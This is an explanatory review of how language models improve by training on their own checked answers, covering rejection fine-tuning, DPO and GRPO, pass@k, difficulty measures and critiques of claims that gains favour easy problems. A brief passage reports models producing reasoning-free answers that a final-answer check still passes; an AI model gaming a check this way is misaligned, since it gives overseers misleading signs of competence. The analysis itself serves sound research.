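# Uneven gains when language models learn from their own outputs: easy problems, hard problems and competing skills

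## How does a language model improve on its own outputs, and what makes a problem hard for it?

A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Developers first fit those probabilities to large amounts of existing text. Later training is called post-training, and much of it now uses text that the model itself wrote. In a self-improvement loop, the model generates answers to a set of problems, an automatic check selects or scores them, and the developers train the model on the result, usually for several rounds. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests, and it spares people much of the work of writing solutions.

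The loop usually raises a model's average score, but the average does not show which problems improved. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The model solves each of the 60 easier ones half of the time and never solves the other 40, so it scores 30% on average. If training lifts its success rate on the easier 60 to 80%, its score rises to 48%, though it still solves none of the other 40. Rising accuracy therefore need not mean that a model is learning to solve harder problems, an objection that Wu, Li and Liu (2025) raised in *Progress or Regress?* to how researchers had interpreted such scores.

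### One round of the loop

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic questions, includes this word problem: Scotland has 220 castles, 40 percent of them are ruins, and half of the ruins are unmanned. How many unmanned ruins are there?

The model first writes, say, eight complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because it draws its tokens at random. In two of them, it calculates that 88 castles are ruins and that half of 88 is 44. In the other six, it sometimes stops at 88 and sometimes halves 220 without applying the percentage.

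Next, a short program compares each final number with the reference answer, 44, and marks two rollouts right and six wrong. The program checks only the final number, so a rollout that reaches 44 through faulty reasoning still passes. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess would pass a fifth of the time.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the next round begins with the updated model. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, sampled eight solutions per problem and retrained the original model each round on the newest data. Wu and colleagues sampled fifty and continued training the previous round's model. Both groups first gave the model a pass of ordinary training on the worked solutions supplied with the data sets, before it began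 to learn from its own.

### Three ways to train on checked rollouts

Rejection fine-tuning discards the six incorrect rollouts and trains the model to make the two correct ones more probable, as if a person had written them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the wrong rollouts. It pairs a correct rollout with a wrong one for the same problem and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. Two correct and six wrong rollouts can form twelve such pairs.

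*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that gives every rollout a reward and makes well-rewarded rollouts more likely. In the original version, a separately trained model supplied the reward. With a right-or-wrong check, the reward is 1 or 0, the form given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Training against such a check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

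GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward. For the castle problem the average is 2/8 = 0.25, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the rollout's tokens more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly. The advantages in a group always sum to zero (here, 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0).

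Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which turns the two values into roughly 1.73 and −0.58. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that when nearly all attempts in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages on problems the model almost always or almost never solves. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO weights a small improvement on a problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving that problem in one attempt. This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 3.3 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, while Dr. GRPO gives every problem a weight of 1. Both versions have the same goal, solving every problem, but they divide the training effort among problems differently.

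What each method can learn from a problem depends on how many of the eight rollouts were right:

| Correct rollouts | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO (before division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | nothing to train on | no pairs | all advantages 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 2 examples | up to 12 pairs | 0.75 for right, −0.25 for wrong |
| 8 of 8 | 8 examples | no pairs | all advantages 0 |

DPO and GRPO get no training signal from problems that the model always solves, while rejection fine-tuning keeps training on them unless someone caps the number of examples. None of the three methods gets a signal from problems that the model never solves. Over repeated rounds, the share of hard problems in the self-generated data can shrink, which Ding and colleagues call tail narrowing.

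The methods also differ in which version of the model generates the rollouts. In *DeepSeekMath*'s scheme, rejection fine-tuning and DPO use rollouts from the initial model, while GRPO keeps sampling new ones from the current model, which is called "on-policy" training. In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on-policy rejection fine-tuning did about as well as the fixed-data version early in training and clearly better later. Running the loop in rounds narrows this gap because each round samples new rollouts.

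### One attempt and many attempts

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that one rollout solves it. Two successes in eight suggest a pass rate of about 0.25 for the castle problem, though eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. Over a whole test, pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

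pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.25 and k = 8, this comes to 1 − 0.75^8, or about 0.90. A model that usually gets the castle problem wrong is therefore very likely to get it right at least once in eight tries.

The difference is even larger for problems with very low pass rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested the model Codex on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Its pass rate was 0.9 on a function that adds one to every number in a list, and 0.005 on one that decodes a string whose characters were shuffled in groups of three. By the formula, a model with a pass rate of 0.005 on a problem has about a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 1,024 attempts.

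Putting an observed pass rate into the simple formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate n rollouts, where n is at least k, count the number of correct ones, c, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is the share of all possible sets of k rollouts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. For the castle problem with k = 4, this gives 0.79, compared with 0.68 from the simple formula.

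Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k at larger k. If one model has a pass rate of 0.25 on every problem, its pass@8 is 90%. If another has a pass rate of 0.5 on half of the problems and zero on the rest, its pass@1 is also 25%, but its pass@8 is just under 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. Pass@k at large k therefore measures coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve at least once in many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether training reduces coverage.

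### Hard for people, hard for a model

Many studies sort problems by difficulty labels assigned by people. The best known labels come from MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) presented in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Its five levels follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an organisation that trains students for such contests. Within each subject, level 1 marks the problems people find easiest and level 5 the hardest. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often level 1, and questions from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are level 5. Each of the seven subjects has its own scale, so a level 3 problem in prealgebra may be easier than one in precalculus.

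The alternative is to measure a problem's difficulty by a particular model's pass rate over many attempts. Difficulty then depends on the model. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), two models attempted each mathematics problem sixteen times. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 32.4% of the problems on every attempt, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 42.0%. At least 9.6% of the problems were therefore ones that the larger model always solved and the smaller model sometimes or always failed.

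Human measures of difficulty often don't match what models find difficult. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks. They ranked the questions using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Most human measures, such as school grade or expert rating, had little correlation with this ranking. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving ranked in the hardest tenth of its benchmark, while a college question about classifying an enzyme ranked in the easiest tenth. The number of reasoning steps tracked model difficulty moderately well in GSM8K (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means the same order and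 0 no relation) and not at all in MATH (−0.08). The MATH figure is weak evidence, though, because the data included only level 5 problems, which left little variation for a correlation to detect. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between models' error rates on mathematics questions and ratings on the Art of Problem Solving scale.

Small models can fail completely on problems that people would find only moderately hard. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) searched for problems that models of up to 8 billion parameters could not solve in 1,024 attempts, and found 41 that none of their eleven base models solved. GPT-5, used in place of human raters, rated none of the 41 above 6.5 out of 10 for human difficulty, and at least one stronger model had reproduced the reference answer to each. The researchers selected these rare cases from tens of thousands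 of problems, so the results show that difficulty for people and for models can differ widely, but give little evidence of how often this happens.

In other results, human measures of difficulty predict fairly well what models find difficult. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), models' normalised scores were 93 to 97 on the two- and three-point questions but 71 on the four-point questions, which the examiners intend to be hardest. Part of that drop may come from format, since most of the four-point questions require a written number instead of a multiple-choice answer. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on items that more people solved. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items for which all three human judgments were wrong.

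Human difficulty labels and model pass rates disagree because they depend on different things. Human labels reflect schooling, the length of a solution and the effort it takes. A model's pass rate depends more on whether its training text contained similar solutions, and on operations such as counting, which people find easy but models can get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared 18 models with human raters and found a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds of question, so people tended to do worst where models did best. But its reviewer traced 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to rater error, and careless mistakes are a poor measure of how demanding a question is. Human labels are probably a fair guide to the average difficulty of a large group of similar problems, but a poor guide to how a given model will do on a single problem.

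The pass rate of the base model, meaning the model before the training under study, is a more direct measure of difficulty for the training loop than a problem's label. It determines how often the model produces a correct rollout to learn from. In this sense, a problem is hard if the base model's pass rate on it is low, whatever its label.

Unlike a label, a problem's pass rate changes during training. If the castle problem's pass rate rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the problem is no longer hard for that model. Evaluators therefore have to group problems by the base model's pass rate and keep those groups fixed. If they group by the trained model's pass rate instead, the "hard" group will contain the problems the model failed to learn, and they will find no progress there however much the model improved.

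Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for a related drift inside a model. They trained simple linear predictors to read a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at successive points in GRPO training. As the model improved, the predictions became more accurate for human-based difficulty scores and less accurate for scores derived from other models' success rates. They conclude that model-based estimates of difficulty go out of date as models improve. The comparison is imperfect because the human and model scores covered different sets of problems.

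### What the first loops promised

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran one of the earliest loops of this kind on a language model's reasoning and presented it as a way to learn to "solve increasingly difficult problems". They hoped that each round of correct answers would improve the model a little, so that it could solve slightly harder problems in the next round.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, learned addition much as hoped, staying poor at numbers of a given length until it had become good at numbers one digit shorter. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that the model gets no training signal from problems it fails, so it stops improving once it solves nothing new. As a remedy, they gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. For addition, this let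 the model learn several lengths at once. On GSM8K, the hints hardly helped. Without them, the final model had trained on solutions to only 25% of the training problems and scored 10.1% on the test, up from 3.1% before the loop. With them, it had trained on solutions to 28.7% of the problems and scored 10.7%.

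## What did the first test of gains by difficulty level find?

Wu and colleagues tested whether a self-improvement loop lets a model solve harder problems, and concluded that it mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Later papers repeat this as an established result. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), for example, cites the study as showing that such training biases a model toward easier problems, though the study's evidence for that bias is weaker than the citation suggests.

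The experiments used three open models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and ran for up to five rounds on each of four benchmarks. These were GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions with five options) and MBPP (Python tasks for beginning programmers). All the comparisons below use the first-round model as the baseline, which had been trained only on the supplied solutions.

From round two on, the models learned from their own checked answers under one of three schemes: rejection fine-tuning every round, DPO every round, or alternating between the two. The researchers measured pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer per problem.

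### Scores rose, then levelled off

All three models improved on all four benchmarks under every scheme. For Mistral-7B, the model used in most of the later analyses, Wu and colleagues report these scores (in %):

| Benchmark | After round 1 | Best with rejection fine-tuning | Best with DPO | Best with alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
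| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

These scores come from whichever round did best on the test, which slightly overstates the gains. Some of the gains are also tiny. On MBPP, the rise from 35.2% to 35.8% means the model solved three more of the 500 test problems. The starting score on MATH is uncertain, because the gains printed on the study's charts imply 13.9% instead of 11.6%.

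The researchers point out that the models gained more on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K than on the two benchmarks that were harder for them. This is true in percentage points, but relative to the starting score, Mistral-7B's best result on MATH is a gain of at least 27%, compared with 18% on GSM8K. Which benchmark gained more therefore depends on the measure, and the same is true of the comparison of difficulty levels below.

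After four or five rounds, the scores levelled off or slipped. *Better, Faster* (2026) found a similar rise and decline when Qwen2.5-1.5B went through five rounds of STaR, or of the related method ReST-EM, on medical exam questions. It suggests overfitting to easy-to-learn samples as a possible cause. With the paper's own method, which gathers more of the challenging samples, scores kept rising, though by less each round. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) compared task sets on which the initial pass@1 ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy tended to fall over the rounds when the tasks were too easy, and became unstable when they were too hard.

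No single scheme was best in every case. Wu and colleagues link the best scheme to the share of the first-round model's sampled answers that were correct. They call this share "correct answer coverage", although it is an average pass rate and doesn't measure how many problems the model can solve at least once. One of the schemes that include DPO did best when the share was above 0.5, and they say rejection fine-tuning did best when it was below 0.5. They call the link preliminary, and their table contains an exception, since alternation clearly did best for Mistral-7B on MATH, where the share was 0.143. Some values of the measure are also puzzling, such as 0.629 for Mistral-7B on MBPP, where the model's greedy answers are right only 35.2% of the time.

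### Could the model already solve the newly solved problems?

To find out why scores rose, the researchers collected the problems that a later model answered correctly and the first-round model got wrong, both with greedy decoding. They call this the improvement set. They then sampled up to 64 answers to each of these problems from the first-round Mistral-7B.

The first-round model's success rate climbed quickly with the number of attempts and came close to 100%. It should have kept failing if training had taught the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the loop hardly adds new problem-solving abilities and mainly makes the model better at selecting among answers it could already produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, develop a similar theory, in which a model "sharpens" what it already contains.

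One GSM8K problem from the study's appendix illustrates this. A 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings of 250 calories each, and the task is to find how many grams someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day. In each of the first two rounds of DPO, Mistral-7B's greedy answer was 1,050 grams, which it got by subtracting 200 calories from the bag's 1,250. In some of the answers it sampled in those rounds, the model correctly calculated that 200 calories is 0.16 of the bag, or 48 grams. Of the three greedy answers shown from later rounds, two reach 48 grams the same way and one gives 40.

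The result is good evidence that the model could already sometimes solve most of the gained problems, but it doesn't show that they were easy. A problem with a pass rate of 5% is hard by any reasonable standard, yet the model has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. We would therefore expect near-perfect scores at 64 attempts even if many of the gained problems had started with pass rates of only 5 or 10%. Going from solving a problem once in twenty tries to solving it reliably is a large improvement for anyone who gives the model only one attempt.

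The CommonsenseQA results provide almost no evidence, because random guessing among five options would produce at least one correct answer in eight tries 83% of the time, and almost always in 64 tries. The results on MATH and MBPP are stronger evidence because lucky guesses are much rarer there.

The test also lacks a comparison group. The researchers didn't report how often the first-round model solved, within 64 attempts, the problems that it and the later model both got wrong. If that figure were much lower than for the improvement set, the gains would have gone to the easier of the remaining problems. If it were nearly as high, difficulty would explain little about which problems improved. The improvement set also leaves out problems that the first-round model solved and a later one got wrong.

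*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025), a partial replication from the same research group, trained Mirstral-7B with up to six rounds of DPO. Pass@1 rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 on MATH, while the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed flat. On GSM8K that share was already about 97.5%, which left little room for it to rise. The result on MATH is more informative because the share was only around 60%, and training did not visibly reduce the number of unsolved problems.

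### Less varied answers

If training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favours, its answers should become more alike. Wu and colleagues checked this by sampling fifty answers per problem after each round, separating the correct from the incorrect ones, and measuring the variety within each group in three ways:

- Distinct n-grams: the number of different word sequences divided by the total number of word sequences, averaged over lengths of one to five words.
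- Sentence-BERT diversity: a separate model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers.
- Distinct equations, for GSM8K only: the number of different equations divided by the total number of equations.

All three measures fell over the rounds under all three schemes, for both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than rejection fine-tuning.

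The two ratios exaggerate the decline among correct answers because they fall when a model gets more answers right, even if its reasoning is just as varied. Suppose every correct answer to the castle problem contains the same two equations, 220 × 0.4 = 88 and 88 ÷ 2 = 44. Two correct answers then contain two different equations out of four, a score of 0.5, while twenty correct answers contain two out of forty, a score of 0.05. This flaw can't fully explain the decline, because scores fell for incorrect answers too. Those answers become rarer as accuracy rises, which should push their scores up. The Sentence-BERT measure averages over pairs, so it doesn't depend on the number of answers in this way.

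The researchers suggest that the loss of variety may hold models back on harder and unfamiliar problems, but two findings from Qin and colleagues cast doubt on this. First, when they grouped questions by the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, variety fell most on the easiest questions, where the model needs it least. Variety among correct answers dropped by 43.8% on questions where at least 80% of the samples were correct, and by 19.7% where fewer than 20% were. Second, when they chose training pairs to keep answers varied, the diversity measures rose considerably but accuracy stayed about the same, both for one attempt and for fifty. On MATH, with fifty samples per question in training, the model solved 58.6% of questions within fifty attempts with their full method and 60.6% without it.

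### From grade-school arithmetic to competition algebra

The claim about easy and hard problems comes from a different experiment. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K as before, then tested it after each round on the algebra problems in MATH, which it had not trained on. They tracked accuracy over the whole algebra test, along with a measure they call group disparity:

group disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1.

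A disparity of 0 means the model does equally well on both levels, and a disparity of 1 means it solves nothing at level 5. Overall accuracy on algebra fell over the rounds with rejection fine-tuning and with alternation, but rose with DPO. Disparity tended to grow under all three schemes, and Wu and colleagues infer from this that DPO's improvement came from fitting simpler problems "at the expense of solving more complex ones".

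That phrase implies that the model got worse at level 5. Rising disparity doesn't establish this. The formula can be rewritten as 1 minus the ratio of level 5 accuracy to level 1 accuracy, so disparity grows whenever level 1 improves by a larger proportion than level 5 does. Overall accuracy, meanwhile, is an average over all five levels and rises if the gains outweigh the losses. The two can easily go up together, with or without any loss at level 5. Some invented numbers show the possibilities:

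| | Level 1 | Level 5 | Gap in points | Group disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 35 | 0.875 |
| Both improve, level 1 by a larger proportion | 50% | 6% | 44 | 0.880 |
| Both improve, level 5 by a larger proportion | 44% | 6% | 38 | 0.864 |
| Level 1 improves, level 5 gets worse | 44% | 4% | 40 | 0.909 |

In the second row, disparity rises even though the model has improved at both difficulty levels. In the third, disparity falls even though the gap in percentage points has widened. The last row is the only one where the model improves on easier problems but gets worse on harder ones, and a reader who sees only the disparity and the overall accuracy can't distinguish that row from the second.

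Determining whether the hard problems got worse requires the accuracy on each level. Level 5 accuracy equals level 1 accuracy times (1 − disparity). If disparity rose from 0.875 to 0.880 and level 1 accuracy started at 40%, level 5 accuracy fell only if level 1 accuracy ended below about 41.7%. The study reports whether overall accuracy and disparity rose or fell, but neither its text nor its appendices give separate figures for levels 1 and 5. For DPO, the study therefore supports the claim that easy algebra problems improved proportionally more than hard ones, but not a conclusion about whether the hard ones got worse.

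The case for an actual loss is stronger for rejection fine-tuning and alternation. If accuracy on level 1 fell along with the overall average, a rising disparity means accuracy on level 5 fell too, by a larger proportion. But these models were getting worse at algebra in general after training on grade-school arithmetic, which isn't the same as getting better at easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

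Disparity is also sensitive to chance when level 5 accuracy is low. If level 5 had 300 problems and the model solved 15 of them, solving one fewer would raise disparity from 0.875 to 0.883, a larger change than the one in the second row of the table. The researchers don't describe repeating any training runs, which would show how much disparity varies by chance.

The form of the answers may also have contributed. Every GSM8K answer is a number, while many MATH answers are formulas or other expressions. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) counted MATH test problems in four subjects, including algebra, and found that 88% of those at level 1 have integer or fraction answers, but only 62% at level 5 do. A model that learned from GSM8K to finish with a plain number would therefore lose more accuracy at level 5, however well it reasoned.

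### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of these critical analyses use Mistral-7B, and the comparison by difficulty uses only one pair of training and test sets. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the work on Llama-2-70B, using GSM8K and the alternating scheme. The results for the improvement set and the diversity measures were much the same, but accuracy on MATH rose as the model trained on GSM8K, whereas Mistral-7B's had fallen. The researchers conjecture that larger models generalise better. Size was not the only difference, however, because the 70B run kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small added set.

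No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison by difficulty level on newer models. *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025) also reported the general loss on unfamiliar problems. Using standard methods to train Llama-2-7B and two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on their own answers to GSM8K or MATH problems lowered accuracy on most of the other mathematics test sets. That result doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones.

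Yadav and colleagues come closest to the original pairing. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K and tested them on the MATH problems with numerical answers, which removes the difficulty about answer form. After training on GSM8K, the easier set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 91.2% of level 1 algebra problems and 27.3% of level 5, compared with 81.6% and 21.7% after training on MATH. The disparity was slightly smaller after GSM8K, at 0.70 rather than 0.73, and the order was the same for the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. However, the two runs also differed in learning rate, reward and number of passes over the data. The study also doesn't give each level's accuracy before GRPO on GSM8K, so we can't tell whether that training widened or narrowed the gap.

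Reinforcement learning at a much larger scale has produced the opposite of the pattern that Wu and colleagues describe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tracks the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on MATH by level during training. Levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%, the largest gain. Part of the reason is that levels already above 90% had little room to improve. The model also solved more than half of the level 5 problems at the start, so they were never hard for it in the sense of a low pass rate.

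## Why do a model's own correct answers come mostly from easy problems?

In a self-improvement loop, a model usually attempts every problem the same number of times and trains on its correct answers. It succeeds more often on easy problems, so they supply more of the training data. Several research groups think this imbalance is why gains level off after a few rounds. The imbalance is well documented, but the evidence that it causes the plateau is much weaker.

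### How equal sampling gives unequal data

A model that makes k attempts at a problem with pass rate p gets k·p correct answers on average, and gets none with probability (1 − p)^k. The table shows the results for eight attempts. The last column assumes that the training set has the same number of problems of each kind and that the loop keeps every correct answer.

| Pass rate | Average number of correct answers | Chance of no correct answer | Share of the training data |
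|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | almost zero | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 43% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% | 1% |

With 64 attempts per problem instead of eight, more problems get at least one correct answer. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 almost always gets one, and the chance that a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 gets none falls from 92% to 53%. But every average in the table also grows eightfold, so the shares don't change, and the easiest third of the problems still supplies 89% of the correct answers. Keeping at most one correct answer per problem, with eight attempts, changes the shares to about 61% for the easiest third, 35% for the middle third and 5% for the hardest. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from repeated correct answers to easy problems, and only part of it from hard problems with no correct answers.

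Pass rates can differ this much partly because hard problems tend to need longer solutions. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a five-step solution without error 77% of the time, but a twenty-step solution only 36%.

### Why the next round can be more unequal

Suppose a training set has 100 problems with a pass rate of 0.5, 100 with 0.1 and 100 with 0.01. Eight attempts at each problem give about 400, 80 and 8 correct answers, so the two harder groups supply 18% of the data. If training on these answers raises the first group's pass rate to 0.8 and leaves the other two unchanged, the next round gives about 640, 80 and 8 correct answers. The harder groups then supply only 12% of the data used to train the next model.

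The imbalance doesn't always grow. If the middle group's pass rate also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, the next round gives 640, 160 and 8 correct answers, and the harder groups' share rises to 21%. A group's share shrinks only if its pass rate grows by a smaller factor than the total number of correct answers does. Gains on easy problems are also capped, since a problem the model already solves nine times in ten can add at most 0.8 correct answers to its average of 7.2. The imbalance therefore grows mainly when the model starts to solve problems of middling difficulty reliably but still fails most attempts at the hard ones.

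### What the arithmetic leaves open

Unequal data affects performance on hard problems only because a real model uses the same parameters for all problems and learns from a limited amount of data. If a model stored the solution to each problem separately, seven copies of an easy solution would have no effect on a hard problem. Even with shared parameters and limited data, practice on easy problems could make the model better or worse at hard ones.

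*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* shows the role of limited data. In its mathematical setup, a language model with unlimited samples would score perfectly after one round of self-improvement, however weak it was at the start.

Counting examples also overstates how unequally the model learns from easy and hard problems. An answer that the model already gives nine times in ten can't become much more probable, so training on another copy of it changes the parameters less than training on a rare answer does. And if the model improves less on hard problems than it would have with balanced data, it still improves on them.

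### What the generated data contains

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the imbalance in part of MetaMathQA, a data set of mathematics solutions that GPT-3.5 generated to train other models. This part contains sampled solutions to the MATH training problems, filtered to keep those with the right final answer. Just over half of the problems at level 5, the hardest level, had no generated solution in the data set. Level 5 is the largest of the five levels in the original training set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the generated solutions. The imbalance comes from sampling every problem equally and then discarding wrong answers. It can't be a result of self-training, since the data came from one model and was meant for others.

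Such models may be able to solve the missing problems. When Tong and colleagues sampled more than 100 solutions per problem from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, it solved 90% of a set of 500 MATH test problems at least once. They also found the imbalance was weaker on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough to yield correct answers.

Ding and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in data that a model generated for its own training. With eight attempts per problem, the share of training problems solved at least once ranged from 52.6% for Llama2-7B to 79.8% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Compared with the supplied MATH solutions, the self-generated data differed in three ways:

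- It contained a smaller proportion of hard problems, by MATH's human-assigned levels.
- Its solutions were generally shorter, with lengths peaking at around 200 tokens.
- It had lower perplexity, which means that a language model (here Llama3-8B) found the text more predictable.

The difference in difficulty is the clearest sign of an imbalance, because MATH's difficulty levels don't depend on the model. Lower perplexity is weaker evidence, since language models usually find text written by another language model more predictable than human-written text, even when both solve the same problems. Ding and colleagues describe the tail as narrowing from round to round, but these comparisons are only between self-generated and supplied data, so they don't measure changes between rounds.

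Studies that define difficulty by the model's own success find an even stronger imbalance. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on 7,183 mathematics problems, mostly geometry with diagrams. They sampled 64 answers to each problem and used the results to sort the problems into five difficulty levels of roughly equal size. In the self-generated data, the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the correct answers, while the hardest supplied only 1.5% with 16 attempts per problem.

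*Better, Faster* reports a similar pattern on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B attempted about 8,300 of them ten times each and got more than 500 wrong every time. The researchers had already excluded the hardest questions by removing those that DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, got wrong. On a question with four options, ten random guesses would all be wrong only 5.6% of the time. A model that misses such a question ten times in a row is therefore more likely to be favouring a particular wrong answer than guessing.

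The division into levels is partly circular in both studies. *Better, Faster* ranks the medical questions by how many correct answers the model gave and splits them into four equal groups, so the easiest group must contain the most correct answers. Guo and colleagues also base their levels on the model's success rate, so the level with the highest pass rate predictably supplies the most data. The figures still show the size of the gap. With equal-sized levels, 51.1% against 1.5% means that the model solved the easiest problems about 34 times as often as the hardest.

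### What happens over several rounds

Guo and colleagues call the growing imbalance the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that accumulate to those who already have them. Over five rounds with four attempts per problem, problems with four correct answers made up a growing share of the data, while the share from problems with only one gradually shrank.

The groups appear to be based on the model's success in each round instead of being fixed in advance, so this shift would also occur if the model were improving rapidly on hard problems. It therefore doesn't show that progress on hard problems was lagging.

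In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked individual problems from round to round, mostly with the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 3B. On a set of science exam questions, the hardest entered the training data once or twice over ten rounds, while the easiest entered it 10 to 13 times. Across six data sets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later, and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter also stayed in theirs. If problems moved between quarters at random, both figures would be about 25%. The same problems therefore tend to stay neglected, though staying in the same quarter doesn't show whether the gap between them and the easy problems is growing.

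Answer length also changed. In the first round of Guo and colleagues' experiment, harder problems received longer answers, but by the fifth round they received shorter ones. Answers to the hardest problems had shrunk by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens, while answers to the easiest problems had stayed about the same length.

The model sometimes seems to have skipped the reasoning in its shorter answers to hard problems, although shorter answers could also reflect more efficient solutions. Some self-generated answers had fewer than ten tokens and gave only a conclusion. When GPT-4.1 classified the model's wrong answers on the test, the number without any reasoning rose from 4 before the loop to 36 after it, even though the total number of wrong answers fell. The check may encourage this because it also passes lucky guesses. These make up a larger fraction of the correct answers on hard problems,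 where the model seldom succeeds by reasoning.

When Koh and colleagues deliberately sampled more of the hard questions, their GPT-4o judge marked the reasoning behind correct answers as flawed 9% more often. The few correct answers to hard questions may therefore also be less useful than those to easy ones.

### Does the imbalance cause the plateau?

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of the missing problems directly. On GSM8K, their models improved most at the start and stopped improving after the third round. The researchers then supplied a correct worked solution for every problem the model had failed on all its attempts. Scores rose for every model and every number of attempts they tried, and the plateau became less severe.

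This shows that solutions to hard problems are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of balance. The supplied solutions also contained knowledge that the model lacked and made the data set larger, so any useful new material might have helped. The researchers also measured the plateau on GSM8K but the imbalance in difficulty on MATH, and Tong and colleagues had found that the imbalance was weaker on GSM8K.

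The same uncertainty applies to the results with very few attempts per problem. With one or two attempts, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B scored lower than they had with the supplied solutions alone. Hard problems are especially likely to be left out here, since a single attempt at a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 fails 90% of the time. But a single attempt per problem also yields fewer examples than the supplied data set, which has a solution to every problem, so the models may just have had too little to learn from.

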